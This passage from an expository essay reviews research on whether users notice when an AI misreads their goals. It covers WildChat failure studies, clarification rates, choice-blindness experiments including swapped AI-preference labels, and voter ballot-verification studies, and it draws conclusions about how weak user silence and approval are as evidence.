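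Potts and Sudhof's finding that users gave no overt sign in 79% of failures also comes from WildChat, and it limits how much silence can show. Even if users never complained about a good answer, silence would be only about 1.3 times (1 ÷ 0.79) as likely after a success as after a failure. In longer conversations, where users gave no overt sign in half of the failures, the limit rises to 2. The figure for implicit confirmation in RoomLine, a very different kind of system, was similar, at 1.9.

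Many of the failures in WildChat were factual errors rather than misunderstandings. The most relevant type here is what Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, a plausible answer to the wrong goal. For example, someone might ask for help with a story and get a polished scene that doesn't have the effect they wanted. Silent mismatches were especially common in creative writing. Failures that users did object to were most overrepresented in software development, where users can often run the code and see that it doesn't work.

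### How far to trust the count of invisible failures

One reason to be cautious about silence in a log is that a dissatisfied user may never object. The most common type of invisible failure in the study was the walkaway, in which the user leaves without getting what they needed and without saying so. If the user sends only one message, the log looks the same whether they were satisfied or frustrated.

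Some users who leave come back and try again. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording an instruction from the previous half hour. Anyone reading only the earlier session would have recorded silence. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) likewise described restarting the conversation or switching to another chatbot when their corrections failed. Several inexperienced users said they hadn't known they could give feedback, so their silence wasn't a choice to accept the answer.

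The annotators were AI models, and they didn't always agree. Potts and Sudhof measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For labelling a failure invisible, kappa was 0.46 when the annotators saw only the conversation, 0.70 when they also saw a list of features that AI models had tagged beforehand, and 0.83 when they saw only the list. For the walkaway, it rose from 0.16 with the conversation alone to 0.81 with the list alone. Much of the agreement therefore came from applying the same definitions to the same AI-generated tags.

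The study's finding that users don't mention most failures is more secure than its estimate of how often failures occur. An earlier version, which used a narrower definition of failure and a different Claude model as the annotator, found failures in 18% of 168,563 conversations. The later version found them in 41.7% of a sample of 2,000 single-message conversations. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT failed its users. But the share of failures that were invisible was almost the same in both versions, at 78% and 79%.

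The hardest problem is that nobody asked the users what they had meant. An annotator has to infer the user's goal from the user's words, which is the same task that the chatbot supposedly failed. When an annotator reports a silent mismatch, the chatbot may have misunderstood a user who didn't object, or the user may have been satisfied with an answer that the annotator thought was wrong. Annotators can also miss real mismatches. If a user never mentioned an important constraint, an answer can look perfect to the annotator and still be useless. The first error raises the count of silent mismatches and the second lowers it, and transcripts alone can't show which effect is larger.

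The age of the conversations matters less for silence than for failure rates. When Potts and Sudhof gave the same 2,000 opening messages to newer models, the failure rate fell to under 10%, but the improvement was uneven. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, stalled conversations and answers that drifted off topic almost disappeared, while answers that went ahead where the annotators thought a clarifying question was needed fell only from 39.5% to 21.7%. The annotators agreed poorly on this last category (kappa was 0.21), so the exact figures mean little, but guessing what the user wants does seem to be one of the behaviors that have changed least.

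### Users who can check object more

Users of coding agents often push back. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and they interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. These users were early adopters who could read code, and the most common type was an expert who corrected details while keeping the same goal throughout.

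Chatbot users also object more often than the small number of visible failures might suggest. Shaikh and colleagues classified about 18% of users' messages to chatbots as repairs, in which the user directly corrects a misunderstanding, compared with 3% in a set of conversations where a person played the assistant. The tasks were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the chatbots alone. But the repairs show that people will correct a machine when they notice a problem and think it worth the trouble.

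Silence is more informative when users object often, but only about things they can see. Baumann's team compared ordinary sessions with "vibe coding", in which the agent writes nearly all the code the user keeps. Users pushed back about equally often in both. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines of vibe-coded work, against 0.12 where humans had written all the code. Users who objected to a broken button could still accept an insecure database query, because nothing on the screen showed that it was insecure. Similarly, a user may repeatedly correct an agent's details without noticing that it has misunderstood the project's purpose.

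### How often AI systems ask

If silence is weak evidence, an AI system can ask the user, but it usually doesn't. In the chatbot conversations that Shaikh and colleagues studied, the chatbot tried to clarify something in 2% of its turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. The people who played the assistant in the comparison set also clarified in only 2% of turns, but they were handling well-defined requests such as bookings, and their users rarely had to correct them. A low rate therefore isn't a fault in itself.

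It matters more whether a system asks a question when it needs to. The researchers built a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, using a model that predicted from the first message alone whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. One example was "I need to remove a heart", which could refer to surgery, a photograph or a social media post. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost always responded appropriately when no question was needed. When one was needed, they asked it about 2% of the time.

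The benchmark uses predictions as its right answers, and the predictor was only moderately better than chance on conversations in general. The researchers kept only its most confident correct predictions, which helps, but a reasonable person might still answer some of those messages directly. When the researchers added an instruction to ask for clarification or follow up wherever the predictor forecast trouble, a small Llama model made the right choice 54% of the time, about twice as often as the much larger models. The larger models may therefore have been able to ask but tended not to.

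Chatbots often opened with a phrase such as "I understand" instead of asking a question, and they did so more often than people did. In Sacks's terms, such a phrase is only a claim of understanding. It gives the user nothing to check and may make an objection seem less necessary.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognize ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable interpretation. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant documents made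 them ask even less.

The gap is probably smaller than those two numbers suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent insight was a general tendency to say "ambiguous". They were also older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an earlier study found the same pattern. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had GPT-3.5 take the supporter's part in recorded emotional-support conversations. The human supporters had asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. They also found that training a model on people's preferences between answers made such behaviour rarer. In October 2026, *Let Me Clarify* still described clarifying behaviour as "scarce in practice".

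The evidence on agents is more recent and partly contradictory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked, in 3.5–5.2% of turns compared with about 3%. Anthropic drew on 500,000 sessions from all kinds of users between late 2025 and early 2026, while Baumann and colleagues' data cover a smaller group of developers and run into September 2026. The two teams may also have counted different things as a question. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

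Claude Code made few of these stops to check its interpretation with the user. Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Offering options can reveal a misunderstanding, since each one shows something about how the agent read the request. But if the agent is wrong about the goal, every option may be wrong in the same way.

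### Why a bus stop is different from a goal

A yes about a bus stop differs from silence about a goal in both the kind of response and the subject, and RoomLine makes it possible to separate these differences. For the same kinds of facts, the likelihood ratio was about 94 for a spoken yes and 1.9 for a missing correction after an implicit confirmation. Silence is therefore weak evidence even about simple facts. An explicit question prompts a reply, and callers who heard a wrong value almost never said yes. But callers can leave an error uncorrected for many reasons, such as being impatient, planning to fix it later, or thinking it doesn't matter.

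Misunderstood goals are harder for users to notice than misheard stop names. A telephone system says the name of the stop, so the caller can compare it with the one they gave. A chatbot that has misread a goal usually doesn't state it, so the user has to work it out from a long answer. The mistake is also more convincing. A speech recogniser may choose a stop across town because its name sounds similar, but a language model tends to choose an interpretation that makes sense of the user's words. The user then has to notice that a sensible answer responds to a slightly different request.

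The recordings provide much less evidence about users explicitly saying yes to a wrong interpretation of their goal. Chatbots seldom asked for confirmation, users seldom said yes without being asked, and an outside reader can't be sure what the user wanted. The telephone figures don't apply here, because those callers knew the right value and heard the wrong one spoken aloud. To measure how often people confirm a wrong interpretation, researchers need to know the right one beforehand and introduce the error themselves.

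## Do people notice when their own choice or meaning is restated wrongly?

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have studied this for two decades. They let someone make a choice, secretly replace it with a different one, and see whether the person objects. They call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs each. Three of the 15 rounds contained a swap, which worked like this:

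1. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. Behind each photograph was a hidden card showing the other face.
2. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid a card across the table. The participant expected the chosen face, but the card showed the rejected one.
3. The participant picked up the card and explained why they had chosen that face.

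Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, then described the trick and let people pick out the photographs they thought were wrong. Even counting these late reports, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed slightly more swaps.

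Some people explained their choice by praising a feature that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by mentioning a woman's smile when the woman on the card in their hand looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those explanations and the rest. A user may therefore explain fluently why a restatement is right without having compared it with what they wanted.

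Inattention doesn't explain the result either. In an earlier computer version with men's faces, eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the pictures both while choosing and while explaining, yet they still missed most of the swaps. In terms of the four steps to an objection, they attended to the error but didn't detect it. In the main experiment, 84% of the participants who noticed nothing said they would have noticed if someone had switched the faces.

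Unlike users whom an AI asks "is that right?", these participants were never asked whether the card was correct, and they had no reason to doubt it. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. The 13% is therefore closer to a measure of implicit confirmation, and more people should notice an error when asked explicitly.

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found much the same with things people could taste and smell, which helps answer the objection that nobody cares much which of two strangers is prettier. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again after the researchers had switched the contents of the jars. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even for a switch from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit.

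### Reversed opinions

Moral and political opinions are a harder test, since people have reasons for them and have often stated them before. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 statements on a clipboard. One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come off, exposing a version that said "permitted" instead of "forbidden". Their original rating now expressed the opposite view.

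The experimenter had participants read each reversed statement aloud and then asked, "so you do agree that...?" Many agreed, explicitly confirming a wrong restatement of their view. Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversals in statements of general principle and 49% in statements about current issues. 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

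Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered participants' answers about tax, healthcare and other issues during the final stretch of a Swedish election campaign (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), a tablet moved some of the participants' answers to the other side of an agreement scale. Participants had to say aloud whether they agreed or disagreed, and they could always see a button for changing the answer. They corrected about half of the alterations in each of two experiments, with 140 and 232 people.

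None of these studies reports how often people objected to a correct restatement. The last column assumes that nobody did, so it shows the strongest evidence that acceptance could give that a restatement was correct.

| What the researchers altered | Alterations noticed or corrected at the time | Highest possible likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face | 13% | 1.1 |
| Political answers before the Swedish election | 22% | 1.3 |
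| Moral principles | 34% | 1.5 |
| Moral issues in the news | 49% | 1.9 |
| Policy views on a tablet | 48% and 50% | 1.9 and 2.0 |

The missing rate comes from an online survey in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017). About 3,100 people completed it before the 2015 presidential election. The website showed participants four of their answers and asked about each one whether they would like to change it. For most participants, it had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. They left 55% of the altered answers as they were, and 93% of the unaltered ones. They were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to leave an answer alone if it was unaltered, a likelihood ratio close to the 1.6 in the bad column of the invented example about 1,000 requests.

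Callers to RoomLine did far better, almost never saying yes to a wrong room or date. One reason may be that the researchers presented each alteration as a record of the participant's own answer. People who noticed a problem usually blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person in the Swedish election study suspected a trick. An AI's restatement has less authority than one's own handwriting, which should make users more willing to reject it. On the other hand, the researchers turned opinions into their opposites, whereas an AI's misreading of a goal is often much closer to what the user meant. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

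People are more likely to notice that their answer has been altered when they hold the opinion strongly. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, participants' confidence in their original answer averaged 77 out of 100 when they corrected the alteration and 58 when they accepted it. In Argentina, government supporters were better at catching altered answers about welfare and the economy, while opposition voters were better at catching those about corruption. But in the moral survey, participants missed 31% of the reversals even when their original rating was at the very end of the scale, and people who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no better at noticing.

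Catching one error makes people more watchful, but they often still miss later ones. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, each of whom saw five swaps. Noticing one swap was by far the best predictor of noticing another, but seven of the 12 people who reported a swap when it happened failed to report a later one.

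### Swapped AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to a task that AI developers depend on, in which people compare pairs of AI answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program called a reward model learns from these choices to score new answers. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

Wu recruited 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some comparisons, a new page showed a single answer, labeled as the one the worker had chosen as better, and the worker was asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. The objections came from 11 people.

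In one example, a worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised that answer as specific and accurate.

But that kind of reversal was not typical. Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the worker had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to fit either answer better ("Good response. I like it"). The remaining 9% were the objections. These shares are approximate because AI models sorted the justifications, with some human checking. The justifications that fitted the real choice suggest that many workers still remembered something about it, even though they didn't object to the swapped answer. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected described the swaps.

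Rieznik and colleagues found a similar effect in people's confidence. When participants left an altered answer unchanged, their confidence in it averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for real answers of about the same strength. They call this unconscious detection. A simpler explanation is that some people found the altered answer slightly wrong but not wrong enough to change. In both cases, people accept the answer despite a doubt that asking a different question can reveal.

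The 91% needs qualifying because the sample was small and the workers were judging unfamiliar text written for somebody else. Their original preferences may have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The page also hid the other answer, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both on the screen. AI users who confirm a restatement have the advantage that the request was their own, but like the workers, they usually see only one interpretation.

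Wu then tested how wrong labels affect reward models by training two of them on data in which a random share of the choices had been reversed. The main measure was the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer. This gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and when 33% were reversed for the larger one. The usual check, how often the model scores the better answer higher, changed so little that a developer who looked only at that figure could miss the damage. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

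The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs where the two answers were closest almost destroyed the model's ability to tell good answers from bad, while reversing the 30% with the clearest difference did much less harm. If people are most easily misled about close calls, as the research on opinions suggests, their errors will mostly be in the pairs where wrong labels do the most harm.

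Finally, Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information. The more useful result is that the model trained on this noise still gave its picks high scores, which kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

The two halves of Wu's study are less closely connected than the argument requires. An ordinary annotation tool stores the choice when the worker clicks, so missing a swap on the next page does not make the stored label wrong. The 91% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong in practice, and the reward models were trained on random reversals, not on the workers' mistakes. The two halves connect only where a system stores what the user accepted after a restatement, as when an assistant writes "user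 prefers X" into its memory because the user didn't object.

AI models asked for such judgements can also accept a false account of their own choice. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. But the models' earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first reply gave only a choice, without reasoning, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

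### Restatements that fit almost anyone

Unlike a wrong restatement, a vague one may not conflict with anything the user meant. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving 39 students a personality test and then handing them all the same profile, which each student was told was their own. Forer had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. On average, the students rated the profile's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

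Psychologists now call this the Forer effect. Unlike in choice blindness, the students weren't overlooking an error. A statement like "You are sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved" is true of nearly everybody, so agreeing with it is reasonable. The mistake is to treat the agreement as evidence that the author knows something about that person in particular. People would accept the same sentence from someone who had never met them, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

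If an AI restates a request for a website as "You want something clean, professional and easy to use," almost every customer would agree, including those whose request the AI has completely misunderstood. A simple test of a restatement is to ask how many users with different requests would also have said yes to it.

Generality alone doesn't seem to explain choice blindness. In the moral survey, participants noticed fewer reversals of abstract principles than of concrete issues, but the rates were close (44% and 50%) when the researchers also counted people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Unlike Forer's sentences, a reversed principle contradicts the original, even though both are general.

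People may also accept a wrong restatement more readily when it flatters them. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers falsely told voters that their survey answers were open-minded, and the voters then saw themselves, at least briefly, as more open to rival candidates. The researchers suggest that calling the same answers "wishy-washy" might have produced a different result.

### Approving an interpretation of oneself

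Qualitative researchers have argued for decades about member checking, which closely resembles an AI's restatement. A researcher shows interviewees a transcript, summary or interpretation and asks whether it is right. In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Lincoln and Guba considered this the most important way to establish that an interpretation is credible. Participants can correct facts, add context the researcher missed, and object to a portrayal they find unfair.

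Critics reply that participants may approve an account because they are polite, busy or impressed by the researcher's expertise. They may not recognise their own words in an analysis that combines many interviews, or they may have changed their minds since. Some critics also argue that an interpretation can be correct even if the participant rejects it, for example when someone denies a prejudice that is obvious in the interview. This last argument is weak when applied to AI assistants, because users have far more authority over what they asked for than over what their motives were.

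The Swedish election study comes close to an experimental test of the critics' worry. After participants had discussed their altered answers, the experimenter added them up into a score showing which political bloc they favoured. For 92% of participants, the score conflicted with their stated voting intention or, if they were undecided, with their real answers, yet all of them accepted it as their own. The sum was correct and done in front of them, so anyone who had let the altered answers pass had little reason to object. An AI that confirms small details one at a time and then presents a summary can get the same kind of approval, which adds almost no evidence beyond the earlier confirmations.

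Some AI researchers have nevertheless used people's approval as evidence that summaries of their values are right. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot condensed each conversation into a short card describing what the person thought was important, and the person approved it. About 89% of participants said the process represented them well.

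That is encouraging about how the process felt, but it doesn't establish how accurate the cards were. We would expect a high approval rate for accurate cards, but also for cards as general as Forer's profile. To tell these apart, researchers could give some participants a card written for somebody else and count how many approve it.

Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used prediction rather than approval as their test. An AI interviewed more than 1,000 people for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to a large social survey. Its predictions matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. A vague description of a person would fail this test because it wouldn't help predict how their answers differ from anyone else's.

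### Does an accepted restatement become what the person wants?

The argument so far assumes that people have a definite preference, which a restatement gets right or wrong. Many psychologists think people form their preferences partly while answering questions about them. If so, a user who accepts a "wrong" restatement may come to want what it describes, and there may then be no error to detect.

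Hall and colleagues preferred to see the results of their moral survey as a sign of flexibility that ordinary surveys fail to reveal. They also took seriously the view that an opinion people will reverse within minutes was never a real opinion. But on that view, about half of the Swedish opinions in the study, on the most prominent moral issues of the day, would not count as real.

Strandberg and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the changes last. They asked participants about the same policies again on paper, a few minutes later and after about a week. When participants had accepted an altered answer, their answer a few minutes later was on the altered side of the scale 73% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. After a week, the figures were 41% and 47%. Among answers that the researchers had not altered, 12% and 17% had changed sides after a week.

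Comparing accepted alterations with unaltered answers exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted alterations to opinions they held less confidently, and such opinions may drift anyway. A fairer comparison also includes the alterations that people corrected, because the answers to alter were chosen at random. Counted this way, about 26% of altered answers were on the other side after a week in the first experiment and 27% in the second. If alterations had no effect on people who corrected them, accepting one changed a person's side a week later in about 27% of cases in the first experiment and 21% in the second. That is a large effect for a few minutes with a tablet, but it also means that people did not come to believe most of the restatements they accepted.

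Explaining an altered answer made people's later answers shift more. Half of the participants only stated their answer, and the other half also gave reasons for it. Across both experiments, accepted alterations moved later answers further than corrected ones did, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale among participants who only stated their answer and about 26 points among those who also gave reasons. How long participants talked made no measurable difference. Asking a user to explain why a restatement is right may therefore strengthen a misunderstanding that the user has already missed.

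Other studies found less lasting change. Taya and colleagues had people rate the faces individually later on the same day. A swap had weakened their preference for the face they originally chose but had not reversed it. The 25 people who rated the faces again about 16 days later showed no visible effect, though with so few people, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Results for voting also conflict. In the Swedish election study, 10% of participants with altered answers switched from one bloc to the other by the end of the session, and another 19% went from a definite intention to being undecided. The headline figure of 48% open to a change also counts people who were undecided from the start. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues tried the same method on 56 people in the street, and none switched candidates. At the Swedish rate, five or six would have. Online, 5% changed their voting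 intention after seeing altered answers, against 3.9% of those who saw only their real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People can accept a false account of their views on several policies and still keep a voting intention that is based on something else.

These results support a limited version of the objection. Some preferences do form during the conversation, and a restatement can help form them. But most people who saw their real answers were still on the same side a week later, so on most of these questions people had a view that a restatement could get wrong.

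If people change their minds to match a restatement they accepted, that doesn't prove the restatement was harmless, either. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the researchers then altered some of their answers. When people missed an alteration, most of their later answers moved towards the false version, but that didn't make the false version correct. The process that changes what people want can evidently also change what they believe about facts, and accepting a restatement feels much the same in both cases.

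The objection is strongest for matters of taste. Someone who accepts the wrong colour scheme for a website may grow to like it, so the mistake does little harm. The objection is much weaker when the user's wishes depend on facts outside the conversation. The user who approved deleting every file untouched for a year might come to prefer a nearly empty folder, but would still need the signed contract that was deleted.

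## Do people check an AI's interpretation before approving it?

Participants in the choice-blindness experiments had no reason to suspect a switch, and most experimenters never asked them to check for one. An AI that requests approval does ask the user to check. The user then has to look at the AI's interpretation and notice what is wrong with it, which are the second and third of the four steps to an objection. Someone reading a log of approvals can't tell which step failed, because users click the same button whether they never looked or looked and saw nothing wrong.

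Voting researchers have found a way to tell these users apart. Many voting machines show or print a voter's choices before the vote is final, so that the voter can catch errors caused by a fault or an attack. In a mock election, researchers can make the machine change some votes, then watch whether people look at the recorded choices and whether they object. Voters are in a similar position to AI users, since both know what they wanted and are checking a machine's record of it, although a vote is much simpler than most requests to an AI.

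### Altered votes

*The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines* (Everett, 2007) tested a machine that listed all the voter's choices on a review screen at the end. In one experiment, the software added or removed whole races on that screen, and 17 of 53 people (32%) noticed. In another, it changed the votes in one, two or eight of 27 races, and 37 of 100 people noticed. These rates may be too high, because Everett told people that the software had made changes and then asked whether they had noticed.

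In the second experiment, 95% of participants said they had checked their ballots somewhat or very carefully, yet most of those who missed the changes had spent very little time on the review screen. A user's claim to have checked is therefore weak evidence that they did. When the software had changed one vote, 29% of participants noticed, compared with 44% when it had changed eight. That difference was not statistically reliable, and Everett concluded that people either checked the screen or didn't.

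For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 241 people voted on touch-screen machines that printed a paper ballot. The screen showed each voter's choices accurately, but the machine changed one of the 13 races on every printout. Voters then carried the paper to a scanner, while an observer noted whether they looked at it for at least two seconds. Of the 91 people who received no special instructions, 36 looked that long and six told a poll worker that something was wrong.

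Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, argued that such totals make people seem worse at checking than they are. In their mock election in Houston, only 25 of 108 people examined their altered printouts, but 19 of those 25 (76%) found at least one wrong vote. Kortum and colleagues concluded that most voters can check a ballot but don't. If that is right, election officials need to persuade people to look, which is easier than improving their eyesight or memory.

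### When looking is enough

The results from Ann Arbor don't fit this conclusion very well. Even if everyone who reported an error had looked at the printout first, only one in six of the unprompted people who looked reported the error. The table gives results for all the groups, with counts calculated from the percentages Bernhard and colleagues reported.

| What voters were told or given | Voters | Looked at the printout | Reported the error to a poll worker |
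|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91 | 36 | 6 |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| A reminder before voting to check the ballot | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| A statement at the scanner that the paper ballot is the official record | 25 | 23 | 4 |
| A question at the scanner about whether they had reviewed every selection | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 13 | 5 |
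| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 20 | 18 |

When a poll worker told voters that the printout was the official record, nearly all of them looked at it, but only four of 25 reported the error. The largest improvement came when voters also had a written list of candidates to compare with the printout line by line. Eight of the 34 people who received a list voted for other candidates, so they could not use it to check the printout. Only one of those eight noticed the error, compared with 73% of those who followed the list.

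Everyone in the Houston experiment also had a list and kept it throughout. Some of their ballots had 40% of the votes changed, and finding a single change counted as success. The 76% therefore shows that people who decide to look can usually find an error if they have a written record to compare with. With only 25 people, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 91%. In Everett's second experiment, people with voting instructions were also more likely to notice the changes. The rate was 60% for those told how to vote in every race, 31% for those told to skip some races, and 18% for those who chose for themselves.

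Another possible reason the lists helped is that people following instructions to vote for unfamiliar names may check their work more carefully than people voting as they please. Researchers would have to let voters write down their own choices beforehand to find out how much of the benefit comes from having something to compare with.

A user who reads an AI's restatement usually has to compare it with their memory of what they meant, like a voter checking a ballot without a list of their choices. If their original request was detailed, they can check the restatement against that, but the request covers only what they thought to write down.

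These figures also limit how strongly acceptance can indicate that a ballot is correct. Even if nobody ever complained about a correct ballot, voters who received no instructions would be only 1.07 times as likely to hand in a correct ballot without complaint as an altered one. For voters given both the list and the question, the ratio could be as high as 7.

### Prompts that led to more checking

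In Ann Arbor, the timing of a prompt seemed to matter. Neither a reminder before voting nor the sign above the scanner had a measurable effect on reports of errors, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group didn't notice the sign. Spoken prompts at the scanner, when voters had the paper in hand but hadn't yet submitted it, had better results, although only the combination of the list and the question raised reporting by a statistically significant amount. For an AI, the equivalent moment is after the restatement appears and before the agent does anything the user can't undo.

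In Houston, 44% of people examined their ballots after repeated reminders on the screen and from the experimenter, compared with 2% of those who got no reminder. A third of voters examined a ballot with five races, but only 14% examined one with 40, so fewer people may read an AI's restatement if it is long.

Knowing that machines can fail may make people more careful. In Everett's second experiment, seven of the 13 people who had closely followed news about the security of electronic voting noticed the changes, compared with three of the 20 who hadn't followed it at all. Few people seem to check without such a reason. In *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots*, Chapman, Baumeister and colleagues (2024) watched 35 people vote both on a pre-printed paper ballot and with a machine, and found no strong habit of verifying the machine's printout.

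Adding more confirmations doesn't necessarily help. *Alternative Review Screen Design for Electronic Voting Systems* compared a single review at the end of the ballot, a confirmation after each vote, and both together. All three were about equally effective, and the single review was the quickest. People may also assume that checking an earlier version covers a later one. When a poll worker in Ann Arbor asked one voter about reviewing the printout, the voter answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." The printout was wrong, although the screen had been right. An AI user who has approved a plan could likewise assume that the finished work matches it.

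### Correct work and a correct interpretation

A voter only has to check whether the printed name is the one they chose, but a user reviewing an AI agent's work can check both whether it is correct and whether it is what they asked for. An agent might write a flawless program that solves the wrong problem, or understand the problem but make an arithmetic mistake.

The first question is much easier to study because researchers can set the task and know the right answer. Their results are only indirect evidence of whether users notice that an agent has misunderstood them, but they show how closely people examine a plausible result before accepting it.

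In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python each to build six small programs with a coding agent. Each task had a written brief and automatic checks that the program had to pass. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement in the brief but passed the checks. In the last two, it visibly failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem.

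Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result (39%). Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of theirs and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The visible failures have no comparable detection rate because participants couldn't hand in a program until it passed the checks.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether a program was right. In 79% of the cases where they handed in a program with a silent defect, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, since the same person tended to give a higher rating on a task where they caught the defect than on one where they missed it. But people who gave high ratings in general weren't necessarily more careful than others.

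The time people took was a clearer sign of whether they had checked. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. In Ann Arbor, voters who noticed the error took about two minutes to get from the printer to the scanner, while the others took 43 seconds. Some of the extra time goes to dealing with the error once it is found. Slowness alone therefore doesn't prove that somebody checked well, but a very quick approval is still a good reason to doubt it.

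### Checks that could not reveal the error

The programmers' main problem was different from the voters'. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something to evaluate the program beyond running the required checks. But in 23 of those cases they did only something general, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk related to the requirements, and 35 of these produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, participants had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

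One program had to add up customers' charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored both refunds and cancelled charges. A participant who tested it with a cancelled charge would have seen the right total and might reasonably have felt reassured. Only a test that included a refund would have exposed the mistake. In terms of the four steps, these participants paid attention, but to things that did not reveal the error.

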